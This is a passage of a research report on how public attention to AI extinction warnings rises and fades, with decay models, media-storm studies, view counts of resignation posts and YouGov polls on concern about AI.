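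Among the ten most popular categories on Digg, politics stories faded fastest and health stories lasted longest. Wang and colleagues do not explain why, and Digg's users were not a representative sample of the public. The StarLink case suggests that AI warnings gain force when political reporters take them up, but the Digg result suggests that each story might then fade faster, even if there were more stories and they put more pressure on Congress.

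A power law declines more slowly still in the long run:

A(t) = A₀ × t^(−b).

Attention that decays as a power law has no fixed half-life. With an exponent of b = 1, attention halves between day 1 and day 2, again by day 4, and again by day 8. A half-life estimated from the first week would therefore be far too short by the third month.

These slower curves can also come from averaging. Wu and Huberman point out that stretched exponentials often arise from a mixture of processes with different timescales, and their own curve averages many kinds of story. Suppose half of all stories have a half-life of one hour and the rest one day. The average curve flattens as the short-lived stories drop out, even though no single story's decay has slowed, so it is a poor guide to any one event.

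### A model of talk and records

A model in which attention comes from two sources can also produce a fast decline followed by a slow one. Scholars of collective memory distinguish communicative memory, which people sustain by talking, from cultural memory, which they sustain through records. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (Candia and Uzzi, 2020) illustrates the distinction with the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the first days, New Yorkers met in small groups to talk about what had happened. Later, newspaper articles, books, memorials and official commemorations reminded them of it.

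Their model treats the two kinds of attention as populations that shrink at different rates. Let u be attention from talk and v attention from records. Then

du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv.

Here r is the rate at which talk turns into records that people consult, p is the rate at which talk dies out without producing such records, and q is the rate at which people stop consulting the records. All attention starts as talk, so u(0) = N and v(0) = 0.

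The first equation is ordinary exponential decline, so

u(t) = N e^(−(p+r)t).

To solve the second, put this in place of u, move qv to the left and multiply both sides by e^(qt). The left side becomes the derivative of v e^(qt):

d/dt [v e^(qt)] = rN e^(−(p+r−q)t).

Integrating from 0 to t gives, as long as p + r differs from q,

v(t) = rN [e^(−qt) − e^(−(p+r)t)] / (p + r − q).

The sum of u and v is total attention:

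S(t) = N [(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r e^(−qt)] / (p + r − q).

This is a biexponential curve, the sum of a fast exponential and a slow one. A share r/(p + r) of the initial attention passes into records, and the rest is lost as people stop talking about the subject.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fast exponential has a half-life of 1.3 days, the slow one has a half-life of 30 days, and r is 0.03 a day. Then p + r is 0.533 a day, p is 0.503 and q is 0.023, and under 6 percent of the initial attention passes into records.

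| Days after the peak | Attention as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 60 | 1.5% |

Attention halves in about a day and a half. Of all the attention the event receives, 47 percent comes after day 10, when attention is down to 5 percent of its peak and most observers would say that the public had moved on. Whether this later attention matters for policy depends on whose it is, and page views don't distinguish a student from a legislator's aide.

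Decay rates differ widely between subjects. In earlier work with other colleagues, Candia had fitted the same curve to citations of papers and patents and to online attention to songs, movies and athletes' biographies. Talk dominated attention to music for about 5.6 years and attention to athletes for 20 to 30 years. The curve's shape may be general, but the rates measured for these subjects can't be applied to AI warnings.

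A good fit also does not prove that talking about an event leads to records of it. Frank (2019), in *How to Understand Behavioral Patterns in Big Data*, derived exactly the same curve from other mechanisms. In one of them, an event starts a fast process and a slow one at the same time, and neither contributes to the other. He suggests testing this by blocking the fast process. If people could not talk about an event, later attention would also shrink under Candia's model, but an independent slow process would continue unchanged. Frank thinks the test would probably require a controlled experiment or an unusual situation.

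Whether records of a warning grow out of public discussion would matter to anyone who wants the warning to last. If they do, more discussion in the first week leaves more records. If records build up independently, an organization could create them directly by publishing regular reports and keeping specialists on staff, even when few people are talking about the danger.

### The change of pace after the first weeks

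Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay*, applied a similar idea to daily data. They assumed that some readers of a Wikipedia article have a temporary interest, so that their views decline exponentially, and that others have a long interest, so that their views follow a power law:

S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α).

They fitted this model to English Wikipedia articles on events between July 2015 and June 2020: 34 earthquakes, 43 aviation accidents, 37 mass murders, 123 terrorist attacks and the deaths of 8,684 notable people. They followed each article for 300 days. The median β was between 0.39 and 0.45 a day in every category, which is a half-life of 1.5 to 1.8 days. The median α ranged from 0.22 for deaths to 0.48 for earthquakes. With an α of 0.3, the slow part halves between day 10 and day 100.

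In all five categories, which included earthquakes and celebrity deaths, the slow part of the decay typically overtook the fast part 10 or 11 days after the peak. But Igarashi and colleagues had excluded articles whose views peaked below 1,000 a day or peaked five or more days after the event, which removed more than half of the articles in each category. Their result therefore describes events that people noticed at once. Attention to a danger that the public notices gradually might follow a different curve.

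Their formula beat three rivals, including the biexponential, in only three of the five categories, and by small margins. The evidence that attention decays in two phases is much stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) covers the deaths of 2,362 people. On average, a death raised mentions of the person by about 9,400 percent in the news and 28,000 percent on Twitter. A power law plus a constant best fit the decline in mentions that followed. The power-law part fell below the constant after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter, and after about a month it made up a quarter of the total.

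*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* proposes that famous people build up a baseline of attention while alive and that death adds a short burst on top. If so, the level at which attention settles after an event may not be caused by the event, which is another reason to compare attention to an AI warning with attention to AI in general.

Attention can also rise again around anniversaries. Igarashi and colleagues saw page views increase again around day 365, so they ended their series at 300 days to keep this increase out of their fitted curves. Mentions of dead public figures had a second, much smaller peak on the first anniversary of their deaths.

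### Hurricanes, bankruptcies and other continuing events

Hurricane damage can last for months, but hashtags naming hurricanes typically received 90 percent of their attention for the year within 1 to 4 days, according to *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020). The paper searched about 10 percent of all tweets from 2009 to 2019 and counted the days directly instead of fitting a formula. Reaching 90 percent took 15 days for Hurricane Harvey, which hit Texas in 2017, and 175 days for Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico the same year and killed more than 3,000 people.

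Maria had the lowest peak among the eight most damaging storms, about a ninth as high as Irma's, which was the highest. The low peak accounts for part of the 175 days, because a small first burst leaves a larger share of the total for later. Puerto Ricans could post little at first because the storm had knocked out 95 percent of the island's cell towers, and the count covered only tweets in English. But Arnold and colleagues attribute the persistence mainly to the extended crisis after the storm. People were still using the hashtag at a relatively high rate a year later.

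This is consistent with the finding that the number of deaths had no effect on how fast interest in crashes faded. Apart from the investigation, a crash with 200 victims is over as quickly as one with 20. Maria kept causing suffering and producing new facts, which gave people reasons to keep posting.

Corporate bankruptcies are also continuing stories, since Chapter 11 usually lets a company keep operating. Jagodnik, Dekel and Bartal (2024), in *Persistence of collective memory of corporate bankruptcy events*, collected 248,936 posts on X, formerly Twitter, about 74 American companies that filed for Chapter 11. They counted a company as persistent if mentions on any day from day 18 to day 30 exceeded the average before the announcement. Forty-eight of the 74 met that standard.

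The biexponential curve fitted both groups better than four other formulas. Its fast part had a half-life of 1.3 days for the persistent companies and 0.9 days for the others. The slow part had a half-life of about 17 days for the less persistent companies but did not decline within the month for the persistent ones. Thirty days is too short to distinguish a slow decline from a permanent leveling off, and one busy day was enough for a company to be classed as persistent. Even so, the initial burst faded about as fast as it does for completed events, and the difference appeared afterwards.

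The AI warnings resemble the bankruptcies more than the crashes, because AI companies keep releasing models and disclosing incidents after each warning. A short half-life in the first week would therefore be normal, and would be weak evidence about attention in the following months.

### Whether attention is getting shorter

Most of these measurements are several years old, and the pace may have changed since. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) identified the 50 most used hashtags at each hour in about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. The peaks were about as high, but hashtags rose to them and fell from them faster. The researchers found similar acceleration in Google searches and Reddit comments, and over longer periods in books and movie ticket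 sales.

They explain it with a model in which topics compete for limited attention, much as social problems compete for space in Hilgartner and Bosk's model. A topic grows because people imitate each other. As they consume more about it, they get bored, and newer topics take over. If people produce and consume content faster, attention rises and falls more steeply but peaks at the same height.

But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found negligible acceleration in Wikipedia traffic from 2012 to 2017 and in citations of physics papers. They suggest that popularity matters less where people are looking for knowledge. Candia and Uzzi nevertheless found that forgetting had sped up among physicists and inventors, based on papers from the same physics publisher and on patents. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured month-to-month changes in the most cited papers, whereas Candia and Uzzi measured how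 citations to each year's papers declined as the papers aged.

A hashtag can leave Twitter's top 50 while people continue to discuss the same issue under another name, so the trend on Twitter does not show that people have lost the ability to follow a subject. A 2026 warning may hold the attention of Wikipedia readers for longer than it trends on a social network, so a decay curve from one platform may be a poor estimate for the other.

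### How a series of events raises the average

Each of these curves tracks attention to a single item, such as one crash, one storm or one hashtag, and one issue can produce many such curves. Someone who stops reading about a particular crash may remain interested in air safety and read about the next one. Clicks and posts also don't capture slow changes of opinion, such as the years-long decline after the 2001 attacks in the share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's main problem.

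Researchers who fit decay curves often treat new developments as a nuisance. García-Gavilanes and colleagues say their model poorly fitted attention to some plane crashes because a second shock, such as the discovery of the black box, came soon after the first. For a public issue, such shocks may be the main reason attention lasts.

The model of talk and records can show their effect. Frank's version of it allows new events to enter at any time. Suppose that each event adds its own curve to whatever attention remains from earlier ones. The area under one event's curve is

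N (q + r) / [q (p + r)].

Candia and Uzzi define an overall forgetting rate, λ = q(p + r)/(q + r), so the area under the decay curve is N/λ. If an event of the same size happens every T days, long-run average attention is that area divided by the interval, or N/(λT). With the illustrative rates used earlier, 1/λ is about 4.3 days.

| Days between events | Long-run average, as a share of one event's peak | Level just before the next event | Level at the same age after a single event |
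|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 43% | 23% | 5% |

With one event a month, attention falls to 3 percent before the second event, about 4 percent before the third, and eventually about 6 percent before each new one. This low point doubles even though the half-lives of talk and records stay the same.

The spacing of the 2026 warnings strongly affects how much attention one still had when the next came. Under the same invented rates, attention to OpenAI's July disclosure would have fallen to about 2 percent of its peak by the time Coxon resigned seven weeks later. Attention to Coxon's post would still have been about 17 percent of its peak when Amodei published his essay four days after it.

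The calculation assumes that attention from separate events adds up. Boredom could make the true average lower. In Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' model, what people have recently read about a topic reduces its appeal, so a second event soon after the first should get less attention than it would have alone. Attention might also reinforce itself. *Unraveling the Origin of Social Bursts in Collective Attention* describes models of online bursts based on Hawkes processes, in which each event makes further events more likely.

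The hurricane data may include a case of reinforcement. In 2017, people were tweeting about Irma long before it made landfall, and Arnold and colleagues think the devastation from Harvey shortly before had primed them. But Irma was also a very strong storm heading for Florida, and one pair of storms is not enough to separate the two explanations. A better test would compare a series of similarly severe events. Attention peaks that shrank as the gaps between events shortened would suggest boredom, and peaks that grew would suggest reinforcement.

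## News coverage and online reach of AI warnings since 2023

Researchers have tracked daily attention to plane crashes and hurricanes, but hardly anyone has published daily figures for AI warnings. Most available figures count coverage of AI in general, compare one month with the next, or give a post's total views by a certain day. They suggest that Coxon's warning in September 2026 reached far more people than earlier resignations did, but they don't reliably show how long those people kept paying attention.

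### Measures of prominence in the news

A keyword count is the number of stories in a given period that contain a chosen word or phrase. Researchers often draw such counts from Media Cloud, a database of online news, or from GDELT, which tracks news in many countries and languages. A count of "AI" rises when editors run more stories about AI, but also when the database adds outlets or the outlets publish more of everything. Dividing the count by the total number of stories largely corrects for these last two effects, and the resulting share is also a closer measure of salience.

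Front-page share is a stricter measure because editors can fit only a few stories on a front page. *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) used 31,034 front-page stories from The New York Times between 1996 and 2006, about 54 a week. Coders gave each story a single topic, so a story about AI and unemployment would have counted toward only one of them. The measure also depends on the front page keeping a consistent format. After the Belgian newspaper De Standaard switched to a tabloid format in March 2004, it had one front-page story a day, so Hardy counted the first three pages instead in her doctoral thesis, *Media Storms* (2016).

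Search interest measures what the audience looks up rather than what editors choose to cover. Google Trends shows a search term's popularity relative to its own peak, not the number of searches, so a rarely searched phrase can show a steep rise after only a few more searches.

### How the choice of keyword changes the answer

Suppose that newspapers run 10,000 stories mentioning AI in one month and 12,000 six months later, while stories that mention both AI and extinction fall from 500 to 200. Only the count that includes "extinction" measures attention to the warnings, which falls by 60 percent even though AI coverage as a whole grows by a fifth.

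Search data have the same problem. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings*, from November 2026, reports a commercial website's estimates for 47 American search terms. People searched for "AI in healthcare" about 250,000 times a year, nearly three times as often as "will AI take over the world". They searched for the latter almost five times as often as "will AI take my job". Search volume is a poor measure of concern, because someone who types "AI in healthcare" may be writing a school essay, and someone afraid for her job may search for a new one. The estimates also look unreliable, since the article's totals for California, New York, Texas, Wyoming and Vermont already add up to its national total of 1.13 million.

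Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) show in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that a keyword count can be far from a count of stories about risk. They took 31 keywords from New York Times articles about AI and nine more from articles about AI failures, then searched GDELT for them in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. The search returned 921,057 links. Removing sites that aggregate news or distribute press releases left 178,172, and they could retrieve the text of only 31,252, partly because of paywalls. Using a language model, they classified about two-thirds of these articles as describing an effect of AI on people or society, good or bad.

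About a third of the articles that a keyword search would count as AI coverage described no effect of AI, catastrophic or otherwise. The missing paywalled articles also matter, because the Wall Street Journal, which charges its readers, carried Coxon's warning on the day he resigned, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*.

### Media storms

Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014), in *Two Faces of Media Attention*, define a media storm as a sudden surge in news coverage of an item that produces high attention for a sustained period. To qualify in their data, coverage of a subject had to

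- reach at least two and a half times its level in the previous week,
- take up at least 20 percent of the front page, and
- last at least a week.

Twenty percent of The New York Times' usual front-page coverage was about 11 stories a week. Hardy adds that a media storm should appear in several outlets at once.

Walgrave and colleagues call the cutoffs "somewhat arbitrary", and the number of storms depends heavily on them. They yield 112 storms in The New York Times over eleven years, about ten a year. In *When it Rains, it Pours*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) instead counted stories that stayed in the news for at least a week and made up 3 percent of coverage at each of at least five outlets over three days. They found 98 in 21 months, about 56 a year. The counts differ partly because the 2023 study tracked individual stories across many outlets, while the earlier one followed topics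 on one front page.

Ordinary coverage tends to stay flat, jump briefly and drop back. Boydstun and colleagues found that in both American and Belgian news, coverage changes less explosively during storms and concentrates on fewer issues. Newsrooms help keep coverage high during a storm. Hardy notes that an editor can't run the same item twice, so reporters look for new angles and sources. Editors told her that they continue for as long as they feel they have to feed the public's "news hunger". But part of the contrast comes from the definition of a storm, which excludes a burst that ends after three days, so a list of storms can't show how many promising stories faded early.

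Litterer and colleagues found that the typical media storm peaks within a few days and then declines gradually, usually lasting at least two weeks. Hardy cites two earlier studies in which similar "media hypes" lasted three weeks. By then, views of a Wikipedia article have usually also stopped falling quickly. Legislatures usually take longer than three weeks to pass a new kind of law.

A media storm can still influence legislators while it lasts. Walgrave and colleagues compared front-page coverage with congressional hearings on 16 domestic topics. In their basic model, a topic's share of hearings was about 0.44 percentage points higher when its average share of front-page stories over the previous three months was one point higher. When they allowed this relationship to differ between storms and other periods, the figure was 0.26 outside storms and larger during them. They think politicians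 ignore weak signals because committees have limited time, then compete to be first to address a subject once it becomes too prominent to miss.

The study doesn't claim that coverage by itself caused the hearings, since reporters and politicians both respond to events. Public concern, measured by Gallup's most-important-problem question, had no significant effect of its own. A media storm about AI might therefore lead to hearings even if few voters name AI as the country's main problem.

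### Coverage and searches around the 2023 warnings

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and more than a million people signed up within days. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* shows, using Media Cloud data, that online news coverage rose sharply only about two months later. By then, BuzzFeed had announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft had put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google had announced a competitor. These business decisions seem to have increased coverage more than the launch did.

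Six months after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots were getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrency had in 2021, when Bitcoin's price peaked, but less than cryptocurrency got after the exchange FTX collapsed. Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* reports that AI coverage overtook cryptocurrency coverage in 2023. Both claims may be right, because a search for "ChatGPT" misses AI stories that don't mention it.

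Business television channels covered ChatGPT more than cable news channels did, and CNBC covered it most. Nisbet and Huge thought a similar reliance on business and science reporters had limited the StarLink story. These counts measure interest in a product, because a story about students cheating with ChatGPT counts the same as one about extinction.

The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 got a muted reception, even though coverage of AI was already high. CNN's media newsletter complained that news organizations had broadly treated it as "just another headline" and that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages. The newsletter did not list or count these outlets. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes an analysis which found that British headlines from early 2023 were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. The two accounts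 seem to conflict, but one concerns placement and the other tone, and a newspaper can print a frightening headline where few people will look.

Google searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and had fallen back toward their earlier level by late that year. Searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright were higher after the spring than before it, so the decline was not simply a loss of interest in AI. This is the closest thing to an observed decline in attention after an AI warning. These changes are hard to attribute to the warnings alone, however, because GPT-4 came out eight days before the date on the pause letter, and new models prompt searches on many AI topics.

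For the next three years the evidence consists mostly of impressions. In *Apocalypse Now?*, a Fox News column of 15 October 2025, Kurtz (2025) asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out" about AI. The column appeared a week before the superintelligence statement, so the statement can't have started the coverage he described. In a podcast of 24 March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse. If both were right, the autumn 2025 surge in coverage was over little more than five months after Kurtz's column. But the podcasters were comparing 2026 with "just a few years ago", and may never have noticed the surge he described.

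Daniel Roher's experience with his documentary about AI risk gives a rough comparison of attention before and after Coxon's post. The film came out in March 2026 to mixed reviews, and Roher told reporters that he had expected it to have a bigger impact. Six months later, in the week after Coxon's post, friends and family began calling him to ask how serious the risks were, Hindustan Times reports.

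### Which AI risks the news reports

Warnings about catastrophe compete for coverage with other AI news, wars and elections. Allaham and colleagues sorted the negative effects reported in the news articles they studied into the categories of the MIT Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall and in left-leaning US outlets, while right-leaning US outlets most often reported malicious actors and misuse. A warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon therefore fits what right-leaning outlets already print, but a warning about a system that escapes its developers' control does not obviously fit the coverage of either group.

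Allaham and colleagues combined almost three years of articles, so their results don't show whether any risk gained or lost attention during that time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups reports of AI harms and near-harms into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. But the shares add up to 100 percent, so a theme can lose share even as the number of stories about it rises. In a year with many stories about fake videos, privacy might appear to fade even if the number of privacy stories stayed the same.

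Journalists also affect what readers think anyone can do about a danger. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. All three presented AI as inevitable but its course as uncertain, often comparing it to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Magalhães thinks the reporters ended up serving the interests of large technology companies. Readers who accept that AI is inevitable could follow the warnings closely and still see no point in licensing it.

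Much AI coverage starts with an announcement and stops soon after. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News that it lacks follow-up on questions such as whether a product worked or how it affected people. Reporters have often moved on to the next release before anyone could answer those questions. If they treat warnings the same way, coverage will depend on a steady supply of new warnings. Follow-up stories could also turn a brief jump in coverage into a long period of heavy coverage.

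### The reach of three resignation posts

Lichtenberg compared the view counts of three posts on X in which safety researchers announced they were leaving OpenAI or Anthropic. Other reporters recorded later view counts for Coxon's post.

| Post | Posted | Views | When someone read the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
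| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Over 110 million | 9 September |
| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Over 150 million | 10 September |

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the 9 September figure, and Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, gives the figure for the next day. After about two days, Coxon's post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's. This is the fairest comparison in the table because both posts were about the same age. Leike's count has no date and may include views from much later, so the gap between his post and Coxon's could be wider than the table shows.

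Even a gap this large needs some caution, because X can change how it recommends posts and counts views, and its number of users also changes, so view counts from 2024 and 2026 may not be comparable. View counts also don't measure how many people saw a post. Lichtenberg writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts", but one account can view a post several times, and a view may last only as long as it takes to scroll past.

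These are running totals, so they measure reach, not duration. Coxon's post gained 110 million views on the first day and about 40 million between the Axios and Fortune articles. We can't calculate a half-life from this apparent drop because both totals are rounded and only the Fortune article gives an hour. Even an exact half-life would describe views of the post, not interest in the warning.

### Why Coxon's post spread further

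Lichtenberg considers whether anger over data centers had prepared the public, whether support from colleagues was decisive, and whether the post set off a cascade, in which people believe a claim because many others repeat it.

When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centers were not a political issue, and opposition to them became a majority view only in February and March 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also says that until Coxon's post, the backlash against AI had centered on tangible costs such as lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. People who already distrusted AI companies may have been readier to believe that the companies were risking their lives. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got about a sixth as many views as Leike, who had left when there was hardly any organized opposition, so anger over data centers can't have been enough by itself.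 The share of American adults who had used a chatbot, among other things, had also grown since 2024, so more people had some reason to care what an AI researcher thought.

Hubinger and two other colleagues of Coxon's, the Anthropic safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Axios judges that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Insiders had also agreed publicly before, when the heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement in 2023 and more than a thousand employees signed the letter on pacing in July 2026. Hubinger went further than either text by giving odds of extinction within a decade and saying that his own employer had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. No one seems to have published the hourly view counts that would show how much his post added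 to the warning's reach.

The cascade explanation is the hardest to test because it gives chance a large role. According to Lichtenberg, a post may cross a visibility threshold because of an algorithm's timing or who happened to share it first. He rightly adds that reach is not evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's. The argument from chance would be strongest if the posts were otherwise alike, but Lichtenberg overstates the similarity when he calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, while Coxon told readers that two companies were gambling with their lives.

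Lichtenberg gives little weight to the break-ins of July 2026, but they had happened only seven weeks earlier and probably mattered. An executive at the cybersecurity company Quest Software told reporters that the Anthropic posts and the Hugging Face hack had together changed what his customers talked about. Coxon also had help from the traditional press, with the story in The Wall Street Journal and an interview with Anderson Cooper on CNN on the day of his post. There are at least five plausible explanations and only three posts, so comparing view counts can't separate the explanations.

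### The wave since September 2026

The warning spread well beyond X within days. Two parents stopped Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on with AI, and a pastor in Miami got questions about it at a Bible study. Soares said the message about extinction "never broke containment until now". He may be understating its reach in 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, though signing a letter is a different kind of attention from raising the subject in everyday life.

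Coverage in September probably met some of the conditions for a media storm. It began suddenly and appeared in many outlets. The Daily Wire lists Variety, TIME and NBC News among those that ran stories, and Fox News interviewed Coxon on 9 September. Nobody appears to have published the front-page shares or weekly counts that would show whether the coverage was also large enough and lasted long enough. Forlini's article, published two days after the post, was an early sign of the fatigue that Hilgartner and Bosk would predict. She began it with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do.

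Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches asking whether AI will kill us all rose by more than 5,000 percent in September compared with August. That is about 51 times as many, but the percentage doesn't show whether searches rose from 100 to 5,100 or from 10,000 to 510,000. Searches for what a person needs to survive rose by 1,026 percent, and searches for water purification tablets and how to make stone tools rose by more than 500 percent. The article draws on a report from Nibble, a learning app that benefits when people want to learn. The comparison covers only August and September, so it doesn't show whether the increase lasted.

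By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published daily or weekly data from Google Trends, GDELT or Media Cloud covering September to December. Without such data, any estimate of this wave's half-life or floor would be a guess. Reporters were still describing bills and campaigns on the subject in early December, but their stories don't show how much coverage it was getting compared with September.

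*GenAI Governance Framing in Online News (GDELT 2.0, 2022–2026)* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) covers 1.1 million articles about the governance of generative AI, but its data stop before September. Measuring the wave of coverage would require running the same search through December, with the earlier years as a baseline, and separately counting articles that mention extinction or loss of control.

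## Repeated surveys of worry about AI and its rank among public problems

Polls repeated over several years can show whether worry about AI outlasts the news coverage of a warning, but they are rare. Our World in Data points out that most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single moment, and that two series by the polling company YouGov are among the few exceptions. They cover job automation and whether robots will surpass human intelligence. YouGov has also asked about extinction several times since April 2023.

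### YouGov's question about the end of the human race

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first result is from 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). YouGov asked again that November. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) reports the result from the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) compares results from March and June 2025.

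| Interviews | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |

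Concern about extinction fell from 46 percent to 36 percent in twenty months, then rose to 43 percent by the following June. The lowest reading so far was 78 percent of the first, whereas views of a Wikipedia article about a crash or an attack typically halve within a few days. The series has no reading from before the pause letter, so it is impossible to tell how much of the original 46 percent was a response to it.

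Some of the movement is sampling error, the difference between a sample's answers and those the whole population would have given. YouGov puts the margin of error at about 3 points for the second April poll and about 4 for June 2025. The usual formula gives a margin under 1 point for the first April poll and about 2 for the November one, though weighting widens both. The margin on a change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If the March and June 2025 polls each had a margin of 4 points, a change between them had to exceed 5.7 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, and the rise was 6. The whole fall from 46 to 36 percent is much too large to be sampling error, but the first three points of it, within 2023, could be.

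Question order could also have affected the answers. In the first poll, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and then about a proposed pause, mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. After critics on social media objected, YouGov dropped the question on machine intelligence from the second poll and moved the pause to after the extinction questions. The second poll began by asking how likely humanity was to end from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes. It skipped the question about concern over AI for people who thought AI could not possibly end humanity. The total was again 46 percent.

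That match is reassuring, but the effects of several changes made at once may have cancelled each other out. Asking several questions about the end of humanity could have raised concern by about as much as removing the mention of "profound risks" lowered it. Both polls also took place soon after the pause letter was published.

The largest drop in the series, seven points between November 2023 and December 2024, coincides with a change of format that could explain some of it. The readings of 3 April and 20 November 2023 come from one-day polls, while those for December 2024 and June 2025 come from surveys of about 1,100 people, conducted over several days, that included many other questions about AI. The April retest suggests that format effects are no more than about 3 points, so at a rough guess at least half of the drop was real. The 2025 recovery happened after the change of format, so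 if the recovery was not real, sampling error is a more plausible explanation than method.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people may be saying how likely they think extinction is, and others how terrible it would be. In the second April poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, so the 46 percent for AI probably includes some people who would call any catastrophe concerning. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). Only 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than for several of the specific causes. YouGov infers that mentioning a cause makes people more likely to say they are worried. This raises the percentages throughout the series but shouldn't much affect how they change from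 poll to poll.

Using AI does not seem to reduce people's worry about it. In April 2023, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Nanji reports that at the end of 2024 the figure was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. If using AI makes people worry, concern should grow as AI spreads, even without new warnings. Alternatively, people who expect AI to become powerful may be quicker both to try it and to fear it.

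### The split of 2026 and the British series

In March 2026 YouGov asked nearly the same question about "a technology" instead of AI. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on* reports that 41 percent were concerned and 45 percent were not. Those who said yes could have been thinking of another technology, such as nuclear weapons, so this result doesn't belong in the series.

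A newer survey followed in September, a week after Coxon resigned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals were concerned about this, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If the share of moderates was between those of the other two groups, the national figure was above the 43 percent of June 2025.

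Concern rose nineteen points among Democrats and did not rise among Republicans, which doesn't look like a national reaction to one frightening post. The gap also began to open earlier. In the March poll, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending humanity. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his supporters may have taken their cue from him. If so, concern could last longer among Democrats, because their politicians have a reason to keep raising the issue, but a law that needs votes from both parties would become harder to pass.

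The earlier recovery in concern doesn't match the timing of the warnings well either. Concern rose between March and June 2025, at least ten months after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and nearly four months before the superintelligence statement. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society also grew, from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025 and 47 percent in June. People seem to have been growing more negative about AI in general, which would raise worry about extinction without any new warning.

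British figures go back further, to 2016, when YouGov (2023) began asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Five percent chose robots or artificial intelligence in 2016, and 7 percent did in February 2022. Soon after the extinction statement of May 2023, the share was 17 percent, and no other cause had gained since 2022. AI was still far behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) and pandemics (29 percent). Because people can pick only three causes, this question comes closer to measuring salience than the American one does.

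Britons ranked AI higher among dangers, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around a tenth. Support for government contingency plans against robots and AI had already risen from 27 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in 2022, when hardly anyone named AI as a likely cause of extinction. It then reached 64 percent in 2023. So people may want preparations for a danger before they rank it among the worst.

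YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after that month's warnings. But on 10 September it asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Answers to that question can't extend the older series.

### The polls of autumn 2026

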